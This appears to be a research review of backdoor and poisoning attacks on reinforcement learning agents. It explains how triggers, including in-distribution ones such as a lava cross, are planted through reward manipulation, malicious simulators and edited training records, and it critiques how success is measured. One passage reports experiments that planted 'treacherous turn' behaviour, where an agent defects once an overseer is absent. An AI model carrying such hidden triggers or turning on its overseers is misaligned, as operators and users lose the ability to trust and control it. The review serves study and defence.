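# Stealthy triggers for poisoning reinforcement learning agents: in-distribution patterns and sparse targeted attacks

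## Reinforcement learning, backdoors and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Engineers use it to build agents that play video games, control robots and manage communication networks. A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in an agent during training. The agent does its task normally until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in what it observes, and then it takes the action the attacker chose.

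Training a good agent takes a lot of data and tuning, so developers increasingly start from agents that someone else has trained. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes these third-party agents as a way for backdoors to enter working systems. Early triggers, such as a patch of odd pixels in the corner of a game screen, were easy to see. Researchers have since studied two ways to make an attack harder to notice. An in-distribution trigger is one that the unmodified environment could produce. A sparse attack alters few time steps in training, shows the trigger at few time steps in deployment, or both.

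### An agent crossing a grid

In a simple reinforcement learning task, an agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal, with lava on some of the squares. Each move is one time step. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps into the lava.

The state is the whole situation, including where the agent, the lava and the goal are. The observation is what the agent sees of that state, which may be the full grid or only the few squares in front of it. The difference matters because a trigger works through the observation. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines a trigger as an attribute of the agent's observation that makes the agent pursue an alternative goal. Many papers nonetheless write "state" for both, and use the letter s in formulas for whatever the agent sees.

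An action is a move up, down, left or right. After each action the agent receives a reward, here 1 for entering the goal square and 0 for anything else. The agent chooses actions using its policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a when it observes s. All the attacks described here are on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network computes these probabilities.

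The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that enters the goal on its third move earns a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

Two other quantities appear throughout the literature. The state value V(s; π) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π. The action value Q(s, a; π) is the return it can expect if it takes action a and then follows π. Suppose the agent is three moves from the goal and otherwise plays perfectly. A step towards the goal has an action value of 0.81. A step back leaves four moves to go, so its value is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. A step into the lava ends the episode and has a value of 0. A wrong move can therefore reduce the expected return by 0.15 or 0.81, depending on where it leads, which is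 why some attackers choose which time steps to attack.

Training pushes the policy towards actions that appear to have high value. Backdoor attacks exploit this by manipulating the agent's training experience so that the target action appears to be the best one whenever the trigger is present. If the target action is "right", the agent will then step right when the trigger appears, whether the square to its right holds the goal or lava.

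### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

An attacker can also fool an agent whose training was clean. In an evasion attack, the attacker waits until deployment and adds a small, carefully computed disturbance to the agent's observation, creating an adversarial input. According to *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), finding the disturbance takes a lot of computation at the moment of attack, and a disturbance that works on one observation often fails on the next. A backdoor attack does this work during training instead. One fixed pattern can then work on any observation, but the attacker needs some way to influence the training or the trained agent.

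Other poisoning attacks use no trigger. Rathbun and colleagues call them policy replacement attacks. The attacker alters rewards or actions during training so that the agent learns the attacker's policy outright. In the grid, such an agent might walk into the lava in every episode, and anyone who tested it would see the problem. A backdoored agent passes the same test because the tester does not know which trigger to show it.

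*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that behaves approximately like a clean policy on inputs without the trigger, and approximately like the attacker's target policy on inputs with it. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) adds the condition that an agent with clean training should perform about equally well with and without the trigger. If the trigger also hurts a clean agent's performance, the experiment may have found ordinary fragility rather than a backdoor.

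### What the attacker controls

Studies differ widely in how much access they grant the attacker. Kiourti and colleagues describe a strong attacker, a company that trains the agent for a client and can alter the observations, actions and rewards passed between agent and environment. Their weak attacker supplies a tampered environment and can alter only observations and rewards, while the client watches the training. Neither attacker can change the learning algorithm or the network's structure. Yu and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker with complete control over the training process, the data and the rewards.

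Some attackers do not interfere with a live training run. In *BAFFLE* (2022), the attacker poisons the stored dataset from which an offline reinforcement learning agent learns. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) covers later stages of the supply chain, and one of its two attacks directly changes the parameters of an already trained agent, without needing training data.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the rewards, even though such control had long seemed essential. Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code computes the reward, so the author of a malicious simulator can neither see nor change the rewards. In the paper's attack, Daze, if the agent ignores the target action when the trigger is present, the simulator executes random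 actions for a while, and these usually go badly. If the agent complies, the simulation continues as though the trigger had never appeared. The agent therefore learns to comply from the developer's unaltered rewards. The researchers also triggered the backdoor on a physical robot, which they describe as the first such transfer from simulation to hardware.

Access matters in deployment too, since someone has to show the agent the trigger. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that someone attacking a real robot may be able to manipulate only some of its inputs.

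The timing of the changes also affects what an attacker can do. In a step-by-step or "inner-loop" attack, the attacker sees the current observation, decides at once whether to add the trigger, and adjusts the reward after the agent acts. In an after-episode or "outer-loop" attack, the attacker reads the whole record of observations, actions and rewards after the episode ends, and edits it before the learning algorithm uses it. On the grid, an after-episode attacker already knows whether the agent reached the goal when making these edits.

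That hindsight allows changes that a step-by-step attacker could not make. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) describes an attacker who finds time steps where the agent chose well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. The agent never took the target action in the environment at those steps, but it learns from a record in which that action seems to have led to a good outcome.

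Editing an episode after it ends may require more access than editing it as it runs, depending on what access the attacker starts with. *SleeperNets* treats the two as equally demanding because it assumes that the attacker has already broken into the training machine. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* considers editing after the episode more invasive because it often requires malware that can reach the machine's memory, whereas a malicious simulator works step by step from the outside.

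### TrojDRL, the usual starting point

TrojDRL, introduced by Kiourti and colleagues in 2019, was one of the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, and most later work uses it as a baseline. The agents played six Atari games, including Breakout, Pong and Seaquest, from images of the screen. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the upper left corner, in a shade that stood out against the background.

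At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamped the patch on the screen image and replaced the reward with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it took any other. The penalty matters as much as the bonus because the learning method that Kiourti and colleagues attacked compares each action with the average action in the same state. If every action under the patch earned a high reward, the agent would learn to value patched screens but not to prefer the target action. In the strong version, the attacker also set the agent's action, choosing the target action in half of the poisoned states and some other action in the rest. In the weak version, the agent chose its own actions. A third, untargeted version rewarded random actions under the patch.

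For the targeted attacks, poisoning about 20,000 of 80 million training states was enough, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. The untargeted attack needed more. With the patch on screen, the targeted agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. Kiourti and colleagues also counted how many consecutive states a Breakout agent survived before it lost a life:

| Breakout agent | Mean states survived with the patch | Mean states survived without it |
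|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted attack | 24 | 660 |
| Weak targeted attack | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| No poisoning | 723 | 613 |

Without the patch, the differences among the agents are small compared with the standard deviations of their results, which range from 364 to 549 states. The patch did not visibly harm the unpoisoned agent, and this meets the condition that rules out ordinary fragility.

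TrojDRL thus used its patch sparingly in training but heavily in deployment. To measure survival, it started from a random state and kept the patch on every screen until the agent lost a life. To measure scores, it showed the patch for almost the whole game. In Breakout, twenty or so patched screens in a row roughly cover the time between two hits of the ball, so the agent needed to miss only once to lose a life. Still, a person watching the input would have seen a patch that the game never draws.

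The fixed rewards are another weakness. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus and penalty can work in every environment. If the target action ends the episode, as stepping into lava does, the agent may do better to accept one penalty, stay alive and collect bonuses at later triggered steps. Fixed bonuses can also worsen ordinary behaviour, because a longer route to the goal passes through more triggered steps and earns more bonuses.

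Raising the bonus can make the poisoning easier to detect. The *Adversarial Inception* study found that TrojDRL and SleeperNets, without limits on their rewards, produced values between −5 and +6 in the Atari game Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. A check for rewards outside that range would catch these changes without false alarms. The original TrojDRL experiments used rewards of +1 and −1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so whether those rewards look suspicious depends on the range a given game uses.

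### The attacker's two aims

Later papers mostly share one statement of what the attacker wants. Write π for the policy that training would produce without poisoning and π⁺ for the poisoned policy. Let a⁺ be the target action and δ(s) the state s with the trigger added. The aims are then:

Attack success: maximise the average over states s of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)).

Stealth: minimise the average over states s of |V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π)|.

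Attack success is the probability that the poisoned agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger. Stealth is how closely the poisoned policy's performance on the intended task matches the unpoisoned policy's in the unmodified environment. If poisoning makes the grid agent take four moves from a square where three would do, its value there falls from 0.81 to about 0.73, a gap of 0.08.

These formulas suit agents that choose from a short list of moves. A robot that can set a motor to any speed in a range will almost never choose one exact value, so for such agents *Beware Untrusted Simulators* replaces the probability with the expected distance between the agent's action and the target action.

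"Stealth" has a narrow meaning here because the formula measures only performance. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in *SleeperNets* that stealth could be defined in several ways, and they chose this definition because earlier work had used a similar one. An attack can score perfectly on it even if the trigger is a glaring patch or the environment could never have produced the poisoned rewards. Claims that a trigger or a poisoned dataset is hard to notice therefore need separate evidence.

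The two aims also conflict, because a higher poisoning rate tends to raise attack success but leaves the agent less unpoisoned training on its real task.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers report attack success as a rate, but some count steps and others count episodes. For *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues generated a normal episode, added the trigger to every observation in it and calculated the probability of the target action at each. That is a rate per step, as is TrojDRL's 99% to 100%. Ashcraft and Karra counted whole episodes in a lava-crossing task much like the grid above, with a pattern of lava as the trigger. Their agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

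Comparing that 94% with TrojDRL's 99% doesn't show that TrojDRL is the stronger attack. The same agent can look reliable or feeble depending on what is counted, how long the trigger stays visible and what the attacker needs to happen. Suppose an agent takes the target action with probability 0.99 at each triggered step, independently of the other steps. It will do so at all of twenty steps in a row only about 82% of the time. If the probability is just 0.1 per step but a single target action is enough to cause a crash, the agent will crash about 96% of the time over thirty triggered steps.

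A high success rate per step also does not always mean much damage. In the Bitcoin trading task in Rathbun and colleagues' *SleeperNets*, the attack made the agent bet everything on a fall in the price 100% of the time. But the agent could reverse the bet the next day, so each triggered step risked only one day's price change. TrojDRL's count of states survived is closer to a measure of harm, though it suits only tasks with a clear moment of failure.

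Papers also measure clean performance differently. *SleeperNets* reports the poisoned agent's return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%, and measures it during training because the victim would see the training curve. Other papers test the agent after training. Poisoning rates can also mislead, because some papers report the attacker's budget and others report the share of steps actually altered. On Breakout, SleeperNets had a budget of 0.03% of time steps but stopped poisoning whenever its success rate was at 100%, so the share it altered fell to 0.001%.

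## What makes a trigger in-distribution

A neural network computes an action from any input of the right size and format, including inputs the agent's environment never generates. This is why TrojDRL's patch works in Breakout, even though the game never displays it. Ashcraft and Karra instead looked for triggers among the things an agent normally sees in its environment.

An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that belong to Ω, the set of all observations that the environment can produce. A pattern in observations outside Ω is called a "simple" trigger or, in later papers, an out-of-distribution trigger.

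Ashcraft and Karra give the example of a hypothetical Breakout agent that receives four numbers instead of a picture: the ball's speed, direction and location, and the agent's own location. The attacker chooses one combination of ball speed, direction and location as the trigger. Ordinary play can produce that combination, so it lies inside Ω. In an experiment with another Atari game, Boxing, they greyed out the top left corner of the screen, which the unmodified game never does, so that trigger lies outside Ω. They also trained a Boxing agent that read the game's memory instead of the screen, using a trigger that multiplied every value by ten and wrapped the results back into the permitted range. They class both Boxing triggers as simple triggers, even though every number the second one produces is a legal value.

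An attacker using an out-of-distribution trigger has to add new observations to training as well as change the rewards, but with an in-distribution trigger, changing the rewards can be enough. For instance, if the environment scatters lava at random on a grid, the attacker can pick one arrangement, such as a cross, and reward the agent for stepping into it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes such a grid. The grid's designers could also force the cross to appear, so that the agent met it often enough to learn the response in a reasonable time. This doesn't change Ω, only how often the agent sees one part of it.

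### Arranging the trigger in the world

An in-distribution trigger helps the attacker mainly at deployment, because it is made of things that belong in the scene and the attacker only has to arrange them. To show a working agent an artificial pattern such as a greyed-out corner, someone has to alter the image after the sensor captures it and before the network reads it. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, consider such access unrealistic for most systems. Artificial patterns are also hard to reproduce physically. Their example is a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits whose trigger is a handful of pixels, which a person with a pen could hardly draw. Even a sticker on a road sign looks different to the network when the lighting, viewing angle or camera changes.

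Reese and colleagues make the same argument, and describe a simulated robot that drives to a target while other objects move around it. The trigger is a formation in which the objects flank or tail the robot. The researchers compare this to malicious bystanders who wait to set off a hidden behaviour in an autonomous machine. The bystanders could do so just by standing in the right places, without access to the machine's software.

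Research on image classifiers had already made a similar distinction between digital triggers, which someone edits into a picture, and physical triggers, which are objects in front of the camera. In an example from Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, the attacker puts a plant beside a coffee cup to make a classifier mislabel the cup. They point out that having to edit pictures between capture and classification rules out real-time attacks, a limitation that physical triggers avoid.

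A trigger that can be placed in the physical world is not necessarily in-distribution. The attack on a real robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* used a printed patch on the floor of a room where no such patch would normally be. With a patch drawn from a family of patterns learned in training, the robot did what the attacker wanted in 83.5% of trials, compared with 34.5% for TrojDRL's fixed pattern. Reproducing an artificial trigger physically is difficult, as Ashcraft and colleagues argue, but this attack shows that it is possible.

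An attacker also cannot always make an in-distribution trigger appear. In the Breakout example, the ball's path depends on the agent's play, so an attacker who cannot steer the ball has to wait for the right combination to occur.

A trigger made from the environment's own patterns can appear without the attacker. Ashcraft and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. If the trigger appears while the buyer is testing the agent, the buyer may notice the strange behaviour or reject the agent for its poor score. If it appears in use before the attacker is ready, it may expose the backdoor. Sometimes this suits the attacker, who then doesn't have to produce the trigger. Usually, though, the attacker wants a pattern that the environment can produce but rarely does.

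### How rare the trigger has to be

Ω is a set, so it specifies which observations are possible but not how often they occur. The word "distribution" normally covers both, and later definitions differ in how they treat frequency.

Ashcraft and colleagues describe in-distribution triggers as signals one would expect to occur naturally in training, testing and deployment. Their out-of-distribution triggers fall outside what people expect to see, or actually see, in that data. What people expect and what they see can differ. In one of their tasks, the trigger is one of about ten million possible colourings of nine wall squares. The environment can produce it, so it belongs to Ω, but a tester who runs a thousand episodes will almost certainly never see it.

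In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues instead assume that no state containing the trigger is also a normal state, and call such triggers "purely out of distribution". Their proofs need this assumption because a state that is both normal and triggered would have conflicting rewards, one from the task and one from the attacker. They kept the requirement in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*.

The grid example shows the conflict. Suppose an agent sees the lava cross in 100 training episodes, and in 95 of them the attacker has changed the rewards so that stepping into the cross gives 1 and reaching the goal gives 0. In the other five, the goal gives 1 and the lava 0. The average reward is 0.95 for the lava and 0.05 for the goal, so the agent learns to step into the lava. If the cross also appeared in 300 ordinary episodes for every 100 poisoned ones, the averages would be 0.25 for the lava and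 0.75 for the goal, and the backdoor would fail. Rathbun and colleagues say in *SleeperNets* that attacks can work in practice without the assumption, as long as the triggered states are rare enough in normal training, but their mathematical guarantees do not cover such attacks.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, define an in-distribution trigger as one that falls within the range of data expected in the environment, depends on conditions that are "exceedingly rare" there, and can be caused deliberately by the attacker. Ashcraft and Karra's Breakout combination might fail the last two requirements, since the ball may often move that way and the attacker may be unable to make it do so.

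### The missing Breakout tile

Vyas and colleagues' Breakout trigger is a gap in the wall of coloured tiles at the top of the screen. Gaps are common in Breakout because the ball knocks tiles out. Vyas and colleagues count this gap as in-distribution. They say it could plausibly occur in the game's observation space but is "not practically possible" under its mechanics.

Whether an observation containing the gap lies inside Ω depends on what "not practically possible" means. It does if some very unlikely course of play would produce the gap. If the rules forbid the gap, the observation lies outside Ω, and by Ashcraft and Karra's definition the gap is a simple trigger like TrojDRL's patch, only better disguised. The rules would forbid a gap surrounded by intact tiles, for example, because the ball has to remove an outer tile before it can reach an inner one. If "observation space" instead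 meant every image of the right format, the patch would also be in-distribution, and the distinction between simple and in-distribution triggers would disappear.

Vyas and colleagues also describe triggers in general as outliers that should appear only when an attacker intervenes. That fits their definition only if "in-distribution" means that a trigger resembles normal observations, rather than occurring among them. Resemblance may be enough to get past a filter that looks for unusual images, as the tile did in their test. But if the game cannot produce the trigger screen, the attacker has to edit it into the agent's input and loses the advantage of arranging the trigger in the environment.

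### Patterns that unfold over time

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues divide triggers into instant ones, which occupy a single time step, and sequential ones, which span several. Each observation in a sequential trigger can be possible even if the sequence is not. On the grid, for example, Ω contains both an observation of the agent at the start and one of the agent next to the goal, but an agent that moves one square at a time never sees them consecutively.

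Ashcraft and colleagues met this problem in their version of the robot task, where the obstacles are blocks that move at random. Their trigger is two blocks that hold fixed positions relative to the robot as it drives, for example one on each side. Two blocks can drift into those positions by chance, so a single reading from the robot's distance sensor can belong to Ω. But randomly moving blocks are unlikely to keep following the robot, and they concede that the series of readings would almost certainly be out-of-distribution.

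One suggested test, which is lenient, counts the trigger as in-distribution if the whole series has a probability above zero. Suppose the blocks have a 50% chance of staying roughly in position from one time step to the next. The chance that they do so for fifty steps in a row is about one in a thousand trillion, so the series passes the test even though nobody would ever see it happen.

Ashcraft and colleagues leave open whether a trigger is in-distribution when its series of observations has probability zero, because an event with probability zero is not always impossible. For example, a block on a continuous floor has probability zero of being at any exact position, yet it is always at one of them. Only a range of positions has a positive probability, so the answer depends partly on how precisely the attacker specifies the trigger. If the series is truly impossible, they say, nobody can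 confidently call the trigger in-distribution, especially for a network that takes a series of observations as input.

Their own networks had no memory, which removes the difficulty for that experiment. A network without memory computes its action probabilities from the current observation oₜ alone:

π(a | oₜ)

Whatever happened earlier, the same current observation gives the same probabilities. The network cannot distinguish blocks that have followed the robot for a minute from blocks that have just drifted into place. The trigger is therefore the single reading, and Ω is the right set to check. A network with memory can use the whole history:

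π(a | o₁, o₂, …, oₜ)

For this network, the right set to check is the histories that the environment can produce. These histories are sequences of observations from Ω, but many such sequences cannot occur in the environment.

A trigger can be in-distribution for one network and out-of-distribution for another in the same environment, because networks differ in how much of the past they use. As *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning* (2019) explains, one image of the game Pong shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction, so an early Atari agent received the last four images together. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) instead used a recurrent network, which receives one image at a time but retains information from earlier ones and can work out the speed of objects.

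The missing tile may be in-distribution in a single image but not across several. Vyas and colleagues followed TrojDRL and inserted it at regular intervals during training. If the tile was back in place on the screens in between, an agent that saw several images together would have seen it disappear and return, whereas a tile knocked out by the ball does not return.

An observer can notice the sequence even if the agent has no memory. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment behaves. Under this distinction, blocks that follow the robot instead of wandering are a semantic anomaly, even if every reading they cause is normal.

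Such anomalies can be difficult to detect. Nasvytis and colleagues found that leading detectors failed to identify disturbances that were correlated over time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander and found that delayed observations remained hard to catch. Both studies concern faults and disturbances rather than backdoors, but they show why checking observations one at a time is not enough.

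### Possible, frequent and inconspicuous

Descriptions of in-distribution triggers often don't distinguish between whether the environment can produce a pattern, how often it does, and whether a person would find it odd. A frequent pattern must be possible, but otherwise none of these properties guarantees another.

| Trigger | Can the unmodified environment produce it? | How often? | Would it look odd to a person? |
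|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner of a Breakout screen | No | Never | Probably |
| One recoloured pixel | No | Never | Probably not |
| Missing Breakout tile | Unclear | Almost never, or never | Probably not |
| Cross of lava on a random grid | Yes | Rarely | Probably not |
| Red sports car in road footage | Yes | Depends on the road | Eye-catching, but not suspicious |

The last column is a matter of judgement. Ashcraft and Karra expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to find, even for a human, but did not test this with people. Their examples of simple triggers include a change to a single pixel, which a person could easily miss. The sports car comes from *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in agents that must respect safety limits. It lists both the car and a coloured patch as examples of an "anomalous element", but unlike the patch, a red sports car can appear on a real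 road.

Frequency also depends on the agent because, as Mittag and colleagues note, its actions help determine what it sees next. A skilled Breakout player often sees a screen with only a few tiles left, while a beginner almost never does. A trigger that is rare early in training may therefore become common later, or the reverse.

Attackers have to balance stealth against precision, because patterns that attract no attention are often common ones. When Reese and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, random words made precise triggers, but people were more likely to notice them. Users could set off the backdoor by accident if the trigger was a common phrase, though such phrases went unnoticed. The lava cross is a compromise because it arranges a common material in a rare way.

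In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that ordinary objects can act as triggers for image classifiers. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A tennis ball worked as a trigger without any poisoning, because the classifier had learned to rely on it from unaltered pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. Likewise, a cross of lava on a random grid is made of ordinary lava, and only the poisoned agent's response to it is abnormal.

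## Experiments with triggers placed in the agent's ordinary surroundings

Much of the published evidence that agents can learn in-distribution triggers comes from two studies led by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, one by Ashcraft and Karra (2021) and a larger one by Ashcraft and colleagues (2025). Both were part of the US research programme on backdoors whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. The programme was already planting triggers that closely resembled TrojDRL's pixel patch in image classifiers, so its evaluation team turned to simpler tasks, mostly without images, that were easy to redesign.

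### Two tasks in one network

Ashcraft and Karra treat planting a backdoor as multitask learning, the common practice of training one network to do several tasks. Here the network learns both the buyer's task and the attacker's. The agent trains in several copies of the environment in parallel. Most copies are clean, while the rest contain the trigger and reward the agent for pursuing the attacker's goal.

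The proportion of triggered episodes matters because the same network has to learn both tasks. The agent may never learn the planted behaviour if there are too few triggered episodes, and may neglect the ordinary task if there are too many. Ashcraft and Karra found that training often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the data was triggered. Reese and colleagues report that the best proportion tended to depend on the environment, the trigger, the planted behaviour and the training method.

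These attacks are not sparse. A share of 10% is about 400 times the 0.025% of training states that TrojDRL altered. The stealth has to come from the trigger's appearance and from the agent's good behaviour without it. Heavy poisoning is less of a problem for the attacker Ashcraft and colleagues assume, who controls the whole training process and has no client watching.

The planted behaviour also differs from TrojDRL's single target action. Here the attacker rewards an outcome, such as entering a lava square, and the agent has to find its own way there, possibly through a dozen different moves. A per-step rate would mean little, so both studies measure results per episode.

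The same training method works with out-of-distribution triggers. Ashcraft and Karra used it on their two Boxing agents, one with the greyed-out corner and one with the scrambled memory values. They reversed the sign of the reward whenever the trigger was active. Both agents averaged a reward of 52 in ordinary games. With the trigger, the average fell to −60 for the agent that played from images and −66 for the one that read the game's memory.

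### A cross of lava

To test an in-distribution trigger, Ashcraft and Karra adapted a task from MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds. In the standard version, according to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* documentation, a river of lava with one safe gap runs straight across a room. The agent has to reach a green square in the opposite corner before time runs out.

Ashcraft and Karra built Parameterized LavaWorld by adding a separate line of three lava squares and making the positions of the river, the gap and the extra line adjustable. The agent sees a seven-by-seven block of squares, encoded as numbers that represent what each square contains. The trigger is a cross or a T formed when the extra line meets the river. Once the agent has seen the pattern, it earns a reward only by stepping into one of the pattern's squares.

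The pattern is in-distribution in this environment, but Ashcraft and Karra designed the environment. A room with one straight river cannot contain a cross, so the pattern became possible only when they added the extra squares. The lava and wall-colour triggers of the 2025 study arose in a similar way. These experiments show that agents can learn a natural trigger when the environment contains one, but they do not measure how often ready-made environments contain a suitable pattern.

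The two success counts, 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and 94 of 100 with it, come from a single agent. A count of 94 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate from about 88% to 97%.

The trigger was also active in all ten parallel copies of this agent's training environment, rather than in only some of them, as is usual. The rewards changed only after the agent had seen the pattern, so episodes in which it never did would still have taught it the ordinary task. Ashcraft and Karra do not report how common such episodes were. They also planted the trigger in an agent that received colour images, but give results only for the agent that received numbers. Vyas and colleagues later reused the environment to test a detector.

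### A pursuer that stops one step short

Ashcraft and Karra's other natural trigger appears in the multi-agent game *Pursuit*. In the standard version, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, a team of pursuers hunts evaders that move randomly around a grid. Each pursuer sees a seven-by-seven section of the grid. When the team fully surrounds an evader, every pursuer involved receives a reward of 5.

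Ashcraft and Karra reduced the game to four pursuers and one evader, and removed a separate reward for standing next to the evader. After training a normal team, they retrained one pursuer with different rewards. It earned the usual reward for surrounding the evader whenever it saw that it was one step from completing the trap, and was penalized if it took that step. The trigger is the nearly completed trap, which arises in ordinary hunts.

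The retrained pursuer learned to stay close to completing the task without finishing it, and its average reward settled at around 250. If each near-completion gave the standard reward of 5, the pursuer must have reached that position at least fifty times in an average episode.

The experiment shows that retraining can plant a new goal in an agent that already works, but not that the goal would stay hidden. Ashcraft and Karra report no score for the retrained pursuer on the ordinary task, and the trigger appears just when the team is about to succeed. A buyer who tested the team would probably see it repeatedly fail at the last step of the hunt. In that respect, the result is closer to a policy replacement attack than to a backdoor activated by a rare signal.

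Reese and colleagues say that the programme explored multi-agent backdoors only briefly, and that its positive results were largely limited to this one. They still consider the subject important because a group of agents might divide a harmful behaviour among themselves or coordinate to hide it, which would make it harder to detect than in a single agent.

The team also experimented with an observer as the trigger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. The researchers built simple environments in which a signal or another agent represented the overseer and the rewards favoured such a turn. No agent developed the behaviour through ordinary training. But the researchers could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or by training the agent to imitate examples.

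### Four environments and a filter on the results

The 2025 study is the more systematic of the two. Ashcraft and colleagues created four environments and trained clean and poisoned agents with several network designs. Three of the environments have in-distribution triggers, while the fourth, LavaWorld, has an out-of-distribution trigger for contrast.

LavaWorld uses the standard task, with one river of lava and no extra squares. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker intercepts the numbers that make up the observation and multiplies them all by a constant, adds a constant to them, or does both. The agent is then meant to walk into any lava square. The original numbers lie between 0 and 10, so adding 20 to each, for example, would produce an observation that the game never generates. Nobody could produce this trigger by rearranging objects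 in the room.

The reward for reaching the goal at step t, in an episode of at most T steps, is

1 − 0.9 × t/T

An agent that uses a tenth of the available time therefore earns 0.91. According to the written description, in triggered episodes the agent earns this reward for reaching the lava and nothing for reaching the goal. The formula Ashcraft and colleagues print for the altered reward doesn't match this description, because it changes the reward only where the original is above zero, and the original reward for lava is zero. The formula would also keep every triggered reward below 0.9, but the poisoned agents averaged 0.94 and 0.95 in triggered episodes, so the written description must be the correct one.

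The table gives success rates for all four environments. In a triggered episode, success means the agent does what the attacker wants. A range in a cell means the result varied with the network design.

| Environment and trigger | Poisoned agents, ordinary episodes | Poisoned agents, triggered episodes | Clean agents, triggered episodes | Poisoned agents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld: rescaled observation | 98–99% | 98% | Not given | Those that learned both behaviours |
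| Randomized LavaWorld: cross of lava | 100% | 93% | 23–25% | Those with at least 90% success on both tasks |
| Colorful Memory: pattern of wall colours | 100% | 100% | 2–5% | Those with 100% success |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium: two blocks at set angles | 98% | 98% | 3–4% | All |

The other columns should be read in light of the last one, which gives the success rate an agent needed to be included in the table. Ashcraft and colleagues included a Colorful Memory agent only if it had a 100% success rate, so the two perfect scores in that row were guaranteed. In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent needed at least 90% on both ordinary and triggered episodes, so an average of 93% is only three points above the lowest possible average.

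These rows cover only agents that were successfully backdoored. In a wider set of Randomized LavaWorld runs, only 13% of the poisoned agents reached 95% success on the triggered task. An attacker could realistically filter agents this way by testing all those they train and releasing only the best, but the filtering makes the 93% and the 100% poor measures of how reliably the method works.

The Safety Gymnasium row has no such filter. It averages results from forty poisoned agents, ten for each of four network sizes, and compares them with results from forty clean ones. This is the study's strongest evidence that a natural trigger can work consistently.

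### When the agent never sees the trigger

Randomized LavaWorld replaces the river with ten lava squares placed at random on an eleven-by-eleven grid, always leaving a safe path to the goal. The trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a plus sign. If the outermost squares are wall, ten randomly placed lava squares form this shape in roughly one grid in two thousand.

Another trigger was an arrow made of three lava squares. The agent had more difficulty learning this trigger when it had to react only to arrows pointing in a particular direction. The agent sees the grid from its own position and has no information about which way it is facing, so the same arrow appears to point in different directions as the agent turns.

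The planted behaviour is stricter than in plain LavaWorld because the agent has to enter one of the five squares of the cross, and other lava doesn't count. Reese and colleagues explain that the altered reward then lasts until the episode ends, even if the agent loses sight of the cross.

That persistence may make the task harder to learn. The agents had no memory in this environment, so an agent that had turned away from the cross could not tell that the rewards were still altered. The same observation without the cross could lead to the ordinary reward in one episode and the attacker's in another. To make learning easier, Ashcraft and colleagues first trained the agents on the ordinary task in a smaller grid with less lava, though they doubt this step was strictly necessary.

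The agent sees only the squares in front of it, so it can reach the goal without ever seeing the cross. During training, the researchers put the cross in or near the agent's view to make sure that it saw the pattern. During evaluation, they recorded whether each agent saw the cross. If the cross was on the grid but the agent never saw it, they counted going to the goal as correct, since nothing had set off the backdoor.

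This scoring rule probably explains why clean agents, which had never earned a reward for entering lava, were credited with success in about a quarter of triggered episodes. They are unlikely to have entered the cross by accident that often, because they reached the goal in 100% of ordinary episodes. More likely, they reached the goal without having seen the cross, and the rule counted this as correct.

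The poisoned agents presumably benefited from the rule too. Suppose that they also missed the cross in 25% of triggered episodes and went to the goal every time. Their success rate in the episodes where they did see it would then be

(0.93 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.91

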